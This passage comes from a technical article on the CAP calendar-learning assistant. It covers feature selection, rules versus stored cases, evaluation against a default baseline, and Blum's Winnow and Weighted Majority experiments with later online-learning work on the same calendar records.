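The example with 16 meetings shows one way this can happen. CAP's records include the attendees' names. If each meeting was with a different person, dividing the meetings by name produces 16 groups of one, each with an entropy of 0. The information gain is 1 bit, more than twice the gain from position. ID3 would split on names first and get every training example right, but the tree would be useless for anyone new. C4.5 reduces this problem by accounting for how finely a feature divides the examples.

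Coincidences are harder to avoid. One of the eight student meetings was shorter than the rest. Suppose CAP had 34 irrelevant features, each of which singled out one of the eight meetings at random. The chance that at least one would single out the short meeting is 1 − (7/8)³⁴, or about 99 percent. A question about that feature would then appear to explain the short meeting perfectly, even though the feature is irrelevant. The deeper parts of a tree are especially vulnerable to such coincidences, because few examples are left there and ID3 still has many features to choose from.

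Trying every combination of features is impractical, because 34 features have about 17 billion combinations and each would need its own tree. Caruana and Freitag instead tested five versions of greedy hillclimbing, which improves a set of features one step at a time. In a simple version, the program first tries each feature alone and keeps the one whose tree predicts best on meetings that were not used to build it. It then tries adding each remaining feature, keeps the best addition, and repeats this until no addition helps. This takes at most 595 trials.

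A greedy search can miss two features that are useful only together, since neither improves the predictions on its own. Starting with all the features and removing them one at a time makes this less likely. The program may also choose features that happen to suit the test meetings, because it judges hundreds of combinations on the same meetings.

Even so, the experiments suggested that hillclimbing could substantially improve predictions on new meetings. Caruana and Freitag also sped up the search by caching, or saving results for reuse. Caching works well with decision trees because removing a feature that a tree doesn't use leaves the tree unchanged, so the program doesn't need to grow it again.

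CAP ended up with a different set of features for each field: 11 for duration, 12 for location, 15 for start time and 16 for the day of the week. The MIT agent instead gives each of its 32 features a weight, so unhelpful features count only a little.

The selected features suited ID3 specifically. When Blum gave two other learning algorithms a larger set of 34 features, their accuracy often improved, so some of the features that had not helped ID3 did contain information about the user's habits. This supports Caruana and Freitag's approach of judging features by how well the learning method performs with them. It also means that a developer who changes the method should select the features again.

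### Stored cases or rules

The two groups disagreed about whether a program should form rules at all. The MIT researchers objected to CAP's method mainly because rules discard detail. In the example, CAP forms the rule that student meetings last an hour, and the rule does not record the one that lasted 30 minutes. A memory-based program would still have that meeting, so it could suggest 30 minutes if a very similar student asked for a very similar meeting.

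Whether this is an advantage depends on why the exception occurred. The stored case is valuable if the professor gives less time to students from outside the group, but misleading if the student had to catch a bus, in which case ignoring it, as CAP does, is better. A single meeting isn't enough to determine the reason. Rules did better than stored cases in the one comparison on real email, which suggests that discarding some of the detail helps.

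CAP keeps its records after forming rules from them, so Blum could test new algorithms on 1,685 of Mitchell's meetings. The rules lose some detail, which affects a particular day's suggestions, but the developers can go back to the records if they find a better way to learn from them.

Maes and Kozierok also argued against rules because a program that revises its rules after each new example may end up with different rules depending on the order in which the examples arrive. Some learning methods do have this weakness, but it mostly doesn't apply to CAP, which grows new trees from scratch every night. Order affects CAP only because older rules stay on its list.

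The MIT researchers, Maes and Kozierok, acknowledged that their method needs more computation for each suggestion, but they didn't consider this a problem because nobody has to answer a meeting invitation instantly. The secretary using CAP, though, is waiting at a prompt, so CAP has more reason to do the slow work in advance. The difference was probably small in practice, since Maes and Kozierok found their agent's reaction times more than satisfactory.

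Both groups wanted people to understand the program's suggestions. A rule is more abstract than the past cases the MIT agent shows, but it also covers suggestions the program hasn't made yet. If the professor decides to limit all student meetings to half an hour, someone reading CAP's rules can see at once which ones are out of date. With stored cases, the user would have to wait for a wrong suggestion or guess which cases might cause one. The advantage of rules shrinks as the list gets longer.

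Mitchell's group also valued being able to track each rule separately. A rule makes a definite prediction whenever its conditions hold, so CAP can count how often it is right and move it up or down the list. Kozierok and Maes claimed that their agent had an advantage over CAP because it estimated the quality of each suggestion. CAP's counts weaken that claim, since a record of 51 correct out of 86 is also an estimate of quality, and its meaning is clearer than a confidence of 0.67 from the MIT formula. But a rule's record is the same for every meeting it covers, while the MIT agent's confidence can be high for one student's invitation and low for another's, depending on how closely each resembles earlier ones.

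At MIT, Kozierok was working on ways to include rules in a memory of cases, both as defaults that other cases could outweigh and as rules without exceptions. She also considered saving space by replacing a set of stored cases with one rule once all or most of the situations the rule describes had occurred. The replacement would lose nothing if all of them had occurred and the user had always done the same thing. If some had not occurred, the program would be generalizing to situations it had never seen, as CAP does.

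## Measuring whether the advice is right

In the early tests, the Carnegie Mellon group compared CAP's suggestions with those of hand-written rules. For the results published in 1994, it compared them with those of a much simpler method that always suggested the user's most common recent choice.

### Learned rules and hand-written rules

In the 1991 comparison, which Mitchell called preliminary, learned rules did about as well as hand-written ones. The learning programs that Dent and colleagues described a year later often did better.

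These comparisons test whether a department that installs CAP loses anything by not paying someone to write rules. They don't measure how good the advice is, because two sets of rules will tie whether both are right 40 percent of the time or 90 percent of the time.

The outcome of comparing CAP with hand-written rules also depends on who wrote the rules and how much effort they made. Rules that a programmer wrote in an afternoon are easier to match than rules from a secretary who has kept the same calendar for ten years. Hand-written rules also become outdated while CAP keeps learning, so a longer comparison would probably favor CAP more.

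### Testing on the next 60 meetings

For the 1994 results, Mitchell and colleagues took the rules CAP learned on one night and tested them on the next 60 meetings in the calendar. They repeated this for the rules from other nights.

The test uses the next 60 meetings, which are not yet in the calendar when CAP learns. They are separate from the 60 meetings that CAP holds back while it shortens its rules. A score on the held-back meetings would be too favorable because those meetings influence which conditions CAP keeps.

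A common way to test a learning program is to set aside some records at random and train it on the rest. With a calendar, this can make the program look better than it is. Suppose a professor starts a project in October and meets a new colleague every Tuesday until December, always in a laboratory across campus. With a random split, the program may learn from the November meetings and then be tested on the first one in October. It will correctly suggest the laboratory, though nobody could have learned that habit before the project began. Testing in time order lets the program learn only from earlier records, so its score includes the mistakes it would make in daily use when colleagues, rooms or habits change.

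The test is harder than daily use in one respect. If a secretary adds five meetings a day, the last of the 60 comes twelve working days after CAP learned the rules. In daily use, CAP would have updated its rules many times by then and might have picked up a recent change.

Sixty meetings are also too few to judge one night's rules precisely. If a set of rules is right half the time in the long run, its score on 60 meetings will usually fall between 37 and 63 percent by luck. The next night's score doesn't help much, because at five meetings a day the two tests share 55 of their 60 meetings. An average over many months is much more reliable.

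Mitchell and colleagues counted a suggestion as correct only if it exactly matched the user's entry. This is a reasonable measure of how much work CAP saves, since the secretary has to replace a wrong room whether the right one is next door or in another building, but it's a poorer measure of how sensible the advice is.

### The default baseline

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple method would have done. The MIT test lacked such a comparison. Mitchell and colleagues used a *default baseline*, which always suggests the most common value for each field in the latest 180 meetings.

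For instance, if 45 of the latest 180 meetings began at two o'clock, and no other time was as common, the baseline suggests two o'clock for every new meeting, whether it is with a student, a dean or a visiting speaker. It will be right a quarter of the time if the pattern continues.

The baseline uses the same number of recent meetings as CAP and can change as new meetings replace old ones, so it is a fairer comparison than a fixed value. If CAP does better than the baseline, the advantage must come from the information about each meeting, such as who is attending.

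### Results for two faculty members

Mitchell and colleagues reported results for two faculty members, User A and User B. On average, 47 percent of CAP's suggestions were correct, compared with 24 percent for the default baseline. With CAP, the secretary would therefore make about 23 fewer corrections per 100 suggestions.

The baseline scored low because the two professors' habits varied enough to make the task difficult, but CAP still found regularities in them. If the professors had held nearly all their meetings in one room, at one time and for one hour, the baseline would have done very well and left CAP little to add.

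The highest and lowest scores both came from User B's calendar. CAP predicted the duration of this user's meetings correctly 69 percent of the time, but the start time only 31 percent of the time. Duration is probably easier to predict because most meetings last one of a few standard lengths, whereas they can start at many different times, some of which are already taken. A working day from nine to six has 18 half-hour starting times, so a random guess would be right about 6 percent of the time. Compared with that, 31 percent is respectable, though the secretary would still have to correct most of the suggestions.

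The default baseline is still fairly weak, because it ignores everything about the meeting. Beating it shows that the features are useful, but not that a program needs decision trees to use them. A stronger baseline would repeat whatever the user chose the last time they met the same person. If the professor sees each student at a fixed hour every week, this method would get most of those meetings right without any rules. The comparison with the default doesn't show whether CAP would have beaten this stronger baseline.

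Blum later used other algorithms on the same calendar records and scored higher than CAP's average of 47 percent. CAP's accuracy also dropped around the boundaries between semesters.

### Accuracy and coverage

CAP can limit itself to rules with good enough track records and leave a field blank when none of them applies. This raises accuracy but lowers coverage, the share of meetings for which it makes a suggestion.

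One evening, CAP had 52 rules for predicting a meeting's location. The top rule covered 33 percent of the later meetings and was right for 95 percent of those. All 52 rules together covered nearly all the later meetings, but with 67 percent accuracy.

In a test of 60 meetings, these percentages work out to about 19 correct suggestions out of 20 for the top rule and about 21 out of 40 for the other 51 rules combined. The top rule therefore supplied nearly half of the correct suggestions and only one of the 20 or so wrong ones.

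The top rule was clearly better than the rest, but 20 cases are too few to show that it was 95 percent accurate. Its long-run accuracy could plausibly have been from about 76 to 99 percent. A rule for the professor's regular room could also fail completely if the professor moved to another building.

The trade-off for User A was similar. A stricter threshold for using a rule raised average accuracy from 52 to 79 percent, but cut coverage from 99 to 32 percent. For 100 meetings, the results for an average field would be roughly as follows:

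| | Correct suggestions | Wrong suggestions | No suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | 51 | 48 | 1 |
| Stricter threshold | 25 | 7 | 68 |

The stricter threshold prevents 41 wrong suggestions but also removes 26 correct ones. Accuracy rises from 52 to 79 percent, but the secretary receives only half as many correct suggestions. A developer who reported accuracy without coverage could make CAP look much more useful than it was.

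The threshold may also remove help where the secretary needs it most. Rules with excellent records probably describe the most routine meetings, such as a seminar that always takes place in the same room, and an experienced secretary can fill in those details easily. Unusual meetings are harder for the secretary, and CAP is also least likely to have a reliable rule for them.

*CalBehav* (2019) describes a later program that learned rules about individual people's behavior from smartphone data, and it reports the same pattern in two people's records. When the program kept only rules with 100 percent confidence, its accuracy was high but its coverage was low. Lowering the threshold raised coverage but reduced accuracy. Users could choose their own threshold, such as 80 percent, much as users of the MIT agent could set the tell-me threshold.

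### When a suggestion is worth making

The best threshold depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose that a correct suggestion saves an amount of time *g*, that a wrong one wastes an amount *c*, and that the suggestion has a probability *p* of being correct. On average, the suggestion saves time if

p × g > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c / (g + c)

A wrong suggestion from CAP wastes only the moment the secretary takes to read and reject it, because the secretary would have had to type the answer anyway. If a correct suggestion saves three seconds and a wrong one wastes one second, CAP saves time overall when more than 25 percent of its suggestions are right. Even its suggested start times for User B, which were right 31 percent of the time, would meet that threshold.

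With these figures, the looser threshold is better for User A, saving about 105 seconds per 100 meetings in an average field, compared with 68 for the stricter one. A secretary who finds wrong suggestions distracting might still prefer the stricter threshold, since this calculation leaves out irritation.

The calculation changes if CAP makes the entry itself and nobody checks it. Suppose a correct entry saves 30 seconds, but a wrong one takes ten minutes to sort out because people have gone to the wrong room or missed the meeting. CAP then saves time overall only if it is right more than 95 percent of the time. The best location rule only just reached that level on one evening, and User A's average of 79 percent under the stricter threshold is far below it.

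Mitchell and colleagues also judged their program, CAP, accurate enough to give advice that the user could override, but not to schedule every meeting on its own. *PEARL* (2026) considers it unclear whether today's language-model agents can be trusted to resolve calendar conflicts.

The scores for separate fields make autonomous scheduling look easier than it would be. A meeting is scheduled correctly only if its duration, location, day and time are all right. CAP got the start time right for only 31 percent of User B's meetings, so it can't have got all four fields right for more than 31 percent. The figure was probably lower, because some meetings with the right time would have had the wrong location or duration.

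A program working alone would also lack the day the user finally chose, which the test records include. If CAP had to choose the day itself, a wrong day could lead to a wrong start time as well.

The verdict doesn't rule out letting CAP act without asking in a few cases. It could fill in a room, for example, when one rule had been right for several hundred meetings and the room was easy to change. The MIT agent's do-it threshold allowed this kind of limited independence. But a rule in CAP would need a much longer record than 19 correct suggestions out of 20 before a user could safely rely on it.

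### What the test could not control

Two people are too few to show how well CAP would work for others. User A was Tom Mitchell, who led the project, and User B was another faculty member. Both had regular classes, seminars and student meetings set by a university timetable. A sales manager who visits new customers all week might have far fewer habits for CAP to learn, while a doctor with fixed clinic hours might be more predictable than either professor. Mitchell's plan to give copies of CAP to other people could have tested this, but the published scores cover only these two.

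The developers also made some design choices by experiment, including the number of recent meetings that CAP learns from. If they ran these experiments on the same records they later used to measure accuracy, the scores would be somewhat too high, because a number chosen to suit those months might not suit later ones as well. With a few such choices and many months of data, this effect is probably small.

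The people entering the meetings had already seen advice from CAP, which sometimes differed from the advice that Mitchell and colleagues were scoring. That earlier advice may have influenced the recorded decisions, and testing on old records can't show what users would have chosen after seeing a different suggestion.

Suppose the secretary accepted 30 minutes only because CAP had already filled it in. If the rules being tested predict 60 minutes, the test counts an error, although the secretary would have accepted that suggestion too. If they predict 30 minutes, the test counts a correct prediction, although the professor may not have that habit. The test can therefore understate or overstate CAP's accuracy. It will tend to overstate it when the rules being tested usually agree with the rules that made the suggestions, because many of the user's choices will match a suggestion only because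 CAP made it.

This could also affect the comparison with the default baseline. The baseline and the rules are tested on the same records, but the people who made those records had been looking at CAP's advice, so the records may match the rules better than they match the baseline. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 47 and 24 percent, because a secretary can't accept a suggested time when the professor is teaching, or send visitors to a room that is too small.

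A better experiment would hide CAP's suggestions for a random selection of meetings. The program would still make predictions, but the secretary would fill in the fields without seeing them, which would take some extra typing. If CAP's accuracy were 47 percent with its suggestions visible and 40 percent with them hidden, the difference would be an estimate of how often people accepted a suggestion they would not have chosen themselves.

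## Raising accuracy with other learning algorithms

CAP's developers shared their records with other researchers, including 1,685 meetings from two years of User A's calendar and 554 from User B's. Blum used these records to test Weighted Majority and Winnow, two algorithms that theorists had studied closely. Each takes a weighted vote among many very simple predictors and changes the weights after mistakes.

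Littlestone introduced Winnow in 1988, and Littlestone and Warmuth described Weighted Majority in 1994. Theorists had proved that such algorithms do very well when the pattern they must learn is simple, even if many features are irrelevant, some of the data are misleading, or the pattern changes over time. Calendar records have all these problems, so the open question was whether a professor's habits were simple enough for the algorithms to do well.

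### Voting with pairs of features

Blum's version of Weighted Majority is based on the guess that two features may be enough to make a good prediction. For example, the type of event and the name of the seminar might be enough to predict the room. The right pair isn't known in advance, so the program tries them all. CAP used 12 features to predict a meeting's location. These form 66 pairs, and the program creates one predictor, or "expert", for each.

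An expert only looks up past meetings. For example, when a graduate student asks for a meeting, the expert for event type and attendee's position finds the last five meetings with graduate students and predicts their most common location. If there have been none, it predicts the most common location in the calendar so far.

Every expert starts with a weight of 1. To make a suggestion, the program adds up the weights of the experts that predict each location and picks the location with the highest total. After the secretary enters the real location, the program halves the weight of every expert that was wrong and leaves the others unchanged. An expert that makes ten more mistakes than another ends up with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, so experts for useless pairs soon have almost no effect on the result.

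The weights also show which features matter. For the location of User A's meetings, the best single feature was the number of people attending, and the best pair was that number and the type of seminar. When Blum ran the program again with triples of features, the best triple contained that pair. But for the duration of User A's meetings, the best pair and the best triple had no feature in common, so a greedy search could easily have missed that triple.

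One weakness of Weighted Majority is that it gives an expert the same weight for all values of its features. An expert that uses the type of event and the attendee's position may predict well for meetings with students but poorly for meetings with faculty, yet its weight is the same for both.

### Specialists for pairs of conditions

Blum's variant of Winnow uses smaller predictors called *specialists*. Each specialist has its own weight and predicts only when its two conditions hold, otherwise abstaining. For example, one specialist predicts when the event is a meeting and the attendee is a graduate student, and another predicts for meetings with a faculty member.

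The program creates a specialist the first time a pair of conditions occurs together. The new specialist abstains on that occasion because it has no past cases. After that, it predicts the most common outcome from the last five times its conditions held.

A specialist therefore resembles a CAP rule with two conditions, except that its conclusion changes with recent cases. Suppose the artificial intelligence seminar has always met on Mondays and moves to Fridays. After three wrong predictions, Fridays make up most of the specialist's last five cases, and it starts to predict Friday. In an older version of Winnow, each specialist would have a separate weight for every possible day. Blum pointed out that this version might make many more mistakes before switching.

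The program halves the weight of a specialist that predicts wrongly. If a specialist is right but the overall prediction is wrong, the program multiplies that specialist's weight by 3/2. If both are right, the weight stays the same.

Suppose a doctoral student asks for a thesis meeting and the program has to suggest a duration. In practice dozens of specialists would make a prediction, but imagine that there are only three (the numbers are invented):

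| Conditions | Last five durations, oldest first | Prediction | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting; student | 60, 60, 30, 60, 60 | 60 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Student; in the user's group | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Single attendee; not at lunchtime | 30, 30, 60, 30, 30 | 30 | 2.25 | 1.13 |

Thirty minutes wins 2.25 to 2.00, so the program suggests 30. The secretary replaces this with 60. The first two specialists were right when the program was wrong, so their weights rise by half, while the third specialist's weight falls by half. If the same situation comes up again, 60 minutes will win 3.00 to 1.13.

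Suppose it does, and the meeting again lasts an hour. This time the program is right, so the first two weights don't change. The third specialist predicted 30 again, because three of its last five meetings had lasted 30 minutes, and its weight drops to about 0.56. Its last five meetings now include three of 60 minutes, so next time it will also predict 60.

Under Blum's rule, a specialist gains weight only when its prediction was correct and the overall suggestion was wrong, because only then would giving it more weight have helped. Blum also tried rewarding specialists for every correct prediction, and accuracy fell, probably because many specialists overlap. Dozens of them may correctly predict the room for a routine weekly meeting, and if all their weights rose every week, they could outvote the few specialists that recognize an unusual case.

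The exact multipliers matter much less. Multiplying by 2 instead of 3/2 made no significant difference, and neither did changing the factor of one-half in Weighted Majority. Choosing a suggestion at random in proportion to the weights, which is recommended in some of the theory, didn't help either.

### Results for the two calendars

Blum presented the meetings to each algorithm one at a time in chronological order. The algorithm made a prediction, received the user's actual choice, and updated its weights before going on to the next meeting. With the same features that CAP used, Winnow was more accurate than CAP for every field and both users:

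| Percent correct | User A, CAP | User A, Winnow | User B, CAP | User B, Winnow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 64 | 75 | 33 | 71 |
| Duration | 63 | 71 | 69 | 73 |
| Start time | 34 | 51 | 32 | 58 |
| Day of the week | 50 | 57 | 37 | 47 |
| Average | 53 | 63 | 43 | 62 |

Most of these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. For a single field, chance produces a standard deviation in accuracy of at most about 1.2 percentage points for User A and 2.1 for User B. Only User B's four-point gain for durations is small enough to leave much doubt.

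Location accounts for about half of User B's average improvement. Weighted Majority, which simply searches for good pairs of features, predicted 67 percent of User B's locations correctly, compared with 33 percent for CAP. User B's choice of rooms therefore followed a pattern that CAP's method failed to capture.

The secretary's habit of accepting CAP's suggestions doesn't explain Winnow's lead either, since it should favor CAP.

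Winnow was also fast enough to learn from each meeting before the secretary began to enter the next. Using CAP's features on a SPARC10 workstation, it processed all 1,685 of User A's meetings in about 30 seconds, or roughly 1/60 of a second per meeting.

### Where the improvement came from

CAP and Winnow differ in several ways at once, so Blum ran further versions to separate the causes. The average scores over the four fields were as follows:

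| Percent correct | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 53 | 43 |
| Weighted Majority, pairs | 57 | 58 |
| Weighted Majority, triples | 60 | 60 |
| Weighted Majority, pairs from 34 features | 63 | 58 |
| Winnow | 63 | 62 |
| Winnow, 34 features | 65 | 63 |
| Winnow, updated overnight | 59 | 56 |
| Winnow, 34 features, updated overnight | 62 | 51 |

Like CAP, the overnight version of Winnow could learn only at the end of each day, when it updated its weights and memories. This lowered its average accuracy by four points for User A and six for User B. Immediate learning therefore explains about that much of Winnow's lead over CAP, which was ten points for User A and nineteen for User B, and the method itself explains the rest.

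Immediate learning probably helps because people tend to enter related meetings together. If a secretary spends an afternoon adding ten weekly project meetings in a room the professor has never used, Winnow can start suggesting the new room after a few corrections. CAP learned only at night, so it would suggest the wrong room for all ten.

Blum also tested whether the algorithms needed a selected set of features, as CAP's decision trees did. Blum removed from the full set only the features that the program could not represent well, such as bitmaps, and those that would be improper for at least one of the four fields. The remaining 34 features form 561 pairs.

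The larger feature set didn't noticeably hurt either algorithm when it could learn after every meeting. Winnow gained one or two points, while Weighted Majority gained six points for User A and none for User B. This gives both algorithms a practical advantage over CAP's method, because a developer can supply everything the calendar records and use the learned weights to determine which features matter.

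When Winnow could update only overnight, however, the larger set reduced its average accuracy for User B from 56 to 51 percent. User B had only about a third as many meetings as User A, so the program had less evidence for telling useful specialists from useless ones, and the delay in updating may have made this worse.

Having so many specialists slows the program less than one might expect. By the end of User A's records, the larger set had produced 59,731 specialists, but only 561 could make a prediction for any one meeting. The program finds those directly in an index without checking the rest. Making all 1,685 predictions took about 90 seconds, compared with 30 for the smaller sets.

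Weighted Majority is slower at first because it consults every expert each time, but it can discard experts whose weights have become very small. It therefore speeds up as it gathers more data, whereas most learning programs slow down. It may, however, discard an expert that does badly at the start but would eventually have been the best. Blum found that a wide range of cut-offs for discarding experts made the program much faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

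### Making fewer suggestions

Winnow can also make predictions for only some of the meetings. Its weighted vote provides a measure of doubt, because the winning outcome may have nearly all the weight or only slightly more than another. In the thesis example, the wrong suggestion of 30 minutes had only 53 percent of the total weight, so a program that required a larger share would have left the field blank.

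At 50 percent coverage, Blum's Winnow program predicted durations with 86 percent accuracy, compared with about 70 percent for CAP. For every 100 meetings, each program would suggest a duration for 50, and a secretary would have to correct seven of Winnow's suggestions and about 15 of CAP's.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

Blum also proved that this version of Winnow can make only a limited number of mistakes under certain conditions. The theorem assumes that some set of *r* specialists never makes a wrong prediction, and that at least one of these infallible specialists makes a prediction for every meeting. If no more than *n* specialists make a prediction for any one meeting, the program makes at most

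2r log₃⸝₂(3n)

mistakes, where the logarithm has base 3/2. The program doesn't need to know which specialists are infallible, and the limit holds however many meetings there are and whatever order they come in.

The proof compares two estimates of the specialists' weights. Each time the program makes a mistake, at least one infallible specialist is right, and its weight rises by half. An infallible specialist's weight never falls. After *M* mistakes, the combined weight of the *r* infallible specialists is smallest if the increases are spread as evenly as possible among them, which gives r × (3/2)^(M/r).

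The total weight can't grow that fast. When the program makes a mistake, the specialists that were wrong have at least as much weight as those that were right. Halving the first group removes at least as much weight as the second group gains. In the thesis example, the total fell from 4.25 to about 4.13. Extra weight can come only from specialists that have not taken part in a mistake before. There are at most *n* of these each time, and none has a weight above 1, so the total is at most *nM*. The infallible specialists can't have more weight than the total, so

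r × (3/2)^(M/r) ≤ nM

The left side grows exponentially with *M*, while the right side grows only in proportion to it, so the inequality fails once *M* exceeds 2r log₃⸝₂(3n).

With CAP's 12 features for location, *n* is 66. If ten infallible specialists covered every meeting, the program would make at most 260 mistakes. With 34 features, *n* rises to 561, more than eight times as large, but the limit rises only to 366. This slow growth helps explain why Winnow handles irrelevant features well.

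It is unrealistic to assume that specialists are infallible for a calendar. Winnow got about 25 percent of User A's locations wrong, or about 420 meetings. That is well above the limit of 260, so no set of ten infallible specialists can have covered the whole calendar. An ordinary exception, such as a student meeting held in a café because the office was being painted, makes a specialist fallible, and so can a changed habit.

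### Specialists as a general model

Predictors that may abstain became useful well beyond calendars. Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, credited Blum with the idea and turned it into a general model of *online learning*, in which a program learns the right answer after each prediction it makes. They called a specialist "awake" when it makes a prediction and "asleep" when it abstains. Their name for the usual kind of algorithm, in which every expert always makes a prediction, was "insomniac".

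Freund and colleagues showed how to convert a large family of "insomniac" algorithms, which need a prediction from every specialist each time, into versions that let some specialists abstain, or "sleep". The converted algorithm runs the original one on the awake specialists as if they were the only ones, then rescales their weights so that their total stays the same. The sleeping specialists' weights don't change.

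For example, suppose the program has to give the probability that a professor will accept an invitation, and two specialists are awake. One has a weight of 0.2 and predicts a probability of 0.9. The other has a weight of 0.1 and predicts 0.3. The weighted average is 0.7. If the professor accepts, the program multiplies each weight by that specialist's probability and divides by 0.7. The weights become about 0.257 and 0.043, so the specialist that gave acceptance the higher probability gains weight and the other loses the same amount. Their total is still 0.3, and the weights of specialists that were asleep don't change.

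An insomniac algorithm is usually guaranteed to do almost as well as the best single expert. That standard doesn't work for specialists, because there may be none that is always awake. Freund and colleagues therefore compared the program with the best fixed mixture of specialists. They measured errors by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the actual outcome, so a confident mistake adds more to the loss than a tentative one.

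Suppose *N* specialists start with equal weights, and the best mixture spreads its weight evenly over *r* of them, with exactly one of the *r* awake each time. The program's total loss is then at most r ln(N/r) higher than the mixture's. This bound doesn't require any specialist to be infallible. If the mixture makes mistakes, the limit on the program's total loss rises by the loss from those mistakes.

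Blum's setting, with its infallible specialists, is a special case of this model, but the newer guarantee doesn't replace the older one. Blum's limit depends on how many specialists are awake at once, which was at most 561 for User A, whereas the limits that Freund and colleagues proved depend on the total number of specialists, which reached 59,731.

Specialists can also replace impractically large sets of experts. Suppose a program predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones from the five digits before it. There are 32 possible sequences of five digits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, tables that give a prediction for each sequence. An insomniac algorithm could use one expert per table. Freund and colleagues got the same guarantee with 64 specialists, two for each sequence, of which only two are awake at a time. They acknowledged that other methods could already do this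 for such a simple problem, and also used specialists for harder ones, such as following the best expert when the best expert changes from time to time.

Specialists are also well suited to sorting news articles by topic. A collection may contain around 100,000 different words, most of which are irrelevant to most articles. Cohen and Singer used one specialist for each word or combination of words, which made a prediction only when those words appeared, and got very good predictions overall.

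### Later results on User A's calendar

Other researchers kept using the CAP records to test new methods, particularly for users whose habits change. Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, changed the experts and how the program manages them. Their program adds a new expert when the overall prediction is wrong and removes experts whose weights fall too low. A new expert learns only from recent meetings, so the user's old habits don't affect it.

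Each expert was a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how strongly each feature points to each possible outcome and combines the estimates as if the features were independent. The best version averaged 55 percent accuracy for User A, compared with 52 percent for a single naive Bayes classifier that learned from all past meetings. It was slightly more accurate than CAP but less accurate than Blum's much simpler Weighted Majority, which averaged 57 percent on CAP's features.

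Kolter and Maloof suspected that the experts were the cause. Features in a calendar often depend on each other. For example, an event that is the artificial intelligence seminar is also a seminar, but naive Bayes counts these as two separate pieces of evidence. An expert that uses a pair of features avoids this problem because it looks up the two values together. Kolter and Maloof analyzed the records and found that pairs and triples of features suited the task better than all the features at once. The best version of their program updated its experts' weights and membership after every meeting. A version that updated them only every 50 meetings had an average accuracy of 53 percent.

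Koychev (2002), in *Tracking Changing User Interests through Prior-Learning of Context*, used CAP's decision trees but changed which meetings they learned from. The program first grows a tree from the most recent 200 to 400 meetings, depending on the field. It then tests this tree on older meetings, and keeps a meeting if the tree is right for at least three of the five consecutive meetings centered on it. It grows a new tree from the recent meetings and the older ones it has kept. The aim is to recover useful old records when a former habit returns.

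This raised the average for User A to 65 percent, compared with 55 percent for the same tree-growing program when it learned from every past meeting. It tied with Blum's best version of Winnow, but the two were good at different things:

| Percent correct, User A | CAP | Kolter and Maloof, best average | Koychev | Winnow, 34 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 64 | 66 | 67 | 76 |
| Duration | 63 | 64 | 79 | 74 |
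| Start time | 34 | 38 | 48 | 53 |
| Day of the week | 50 | 51 | 66 | 57 |
| Average | 53 | 55 | 65 | 65 |

The tie is only a rough comparison of the algorithms. Koychev's program learned only after every tenth meeting, which put it at a disadvantage. But for each field, Koychev chose the number of recent meetings to learn from that gave the best accuracy on these same records, so the program's scores may be somewhat too high.

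The features also differed. They included the duration and day of the last meeting with the same people, and the most common time for meetings with them, so a tree could repeat what the user did last time. This may help explain why even the program that learned from every past meeting did slightly better than CAP. The result surprised Koychev because CAP's designers had limited it to recent meetings so that it would adapt to change. Koychev suggested that details such as the choice of features could be responsible.

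Koychev also defended decision trees by arguing that Winnow and Weighted Majority can't easily produce a profile the user can read. This is partly right. Winnow's highest-weighted rules are easy to read, but a suggestion may depend on hundreds of specialists at once, so reading a few of them doesn't tell the user what the program will suggest.

Bach and Maloof (2008), in *Paired learners for concept drift*, found that as few as two predictors can be enough, one that learns from all past data and one that learns from a short recent period. On problems that included meeting scheduling, the pair did as well as or better than methods that needed more time and memory, including dynamic weighted majority.

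## Finding the limit on accuracy

The best programs for User A, Winnow and Koychev's, averaged 65 percent, so they got about one field in three wrong. A better program could avoid some of those errors only if the *accuracy ceiling* is above 65 percent. The ceiling is the highest accuracy any learner could reach with the available information and the same scoring rule.

A weak learner makes errors because it misses patterns in its records. Other errors would remain even with a perfect learner, and Mitchell and colleagues gave examples from CAP. CAP had no data on whether a room was free, which it needed to predict a location. When the calendar was empty, many times were equally good, and nothing in the records could explain why the user picked one of them. Trips off campus could also disrupt the usual arrangements.

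| Cause of the error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak learner | CAP misses a pattern in the user's choice of rooms | Another program does better with the same records |
| Missing information | Somebody else has booked the usual room | Accuracy rises when the program can see room bookings |
| Interchangeable choices | Two o'clock and three o'clock suit everyone equally well | The user would have accepted the "wrong" suggestion |
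| One-off event | The professor meets a student at an airport during a trip | The user gives a reason that has never come up before |

### Errors that came from the learner

User B's meeting locations were more predictable than CAP's accuracy of 33 percent suggested. Winnow predicted 71 percent of them correctly with the same features, so more than half of CAP's errors were avoidable. Even when Winnow could learn only overnight, as CAP did, it got 62 percent right.

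Blum also ran Winnow with every specialist's weight fixed at 1, so that the program could not favor specialists that had been useful. The results for User B's locations were as follows:

| Percent correct | Learns overnight | Learns after every meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 29 | 65 |
| Learned weights | 62 | 71 |

The version with equal weights and overnight learning did slightly worse than CAP. Adding either learned weights or immediate learning more than doubled its accuracy. User B's choice of rooms was therefore fairly easy to predict, and CAP's low score was weak evidence of the limit on accuracy.

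After this large gain, further improvements were small. Weighted Majority with triples of features and the versions of Winnow that learned immediately all averaged between 60 and 65 percent. Such different methods may have scored similarly because they were close to the limit on accuracy. Blum's tests of longer rules fit this explanation. Specialists with two conditions did much better than those with one, but adding a third condition hardly helped.

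The similar scores don't prove that there was a ceiling near 60 percent. All these programs learned from the same records, so they may have lacked the same information. The averages also don't show how scores differed between fields. Taking the better of Winnow's and Koychev's scores for each of User A's fields gives an average of 68 or 69 percent. That figure is a little high because it selects the better program after the scores are known, but it suggests that 65 percent was not the limit.

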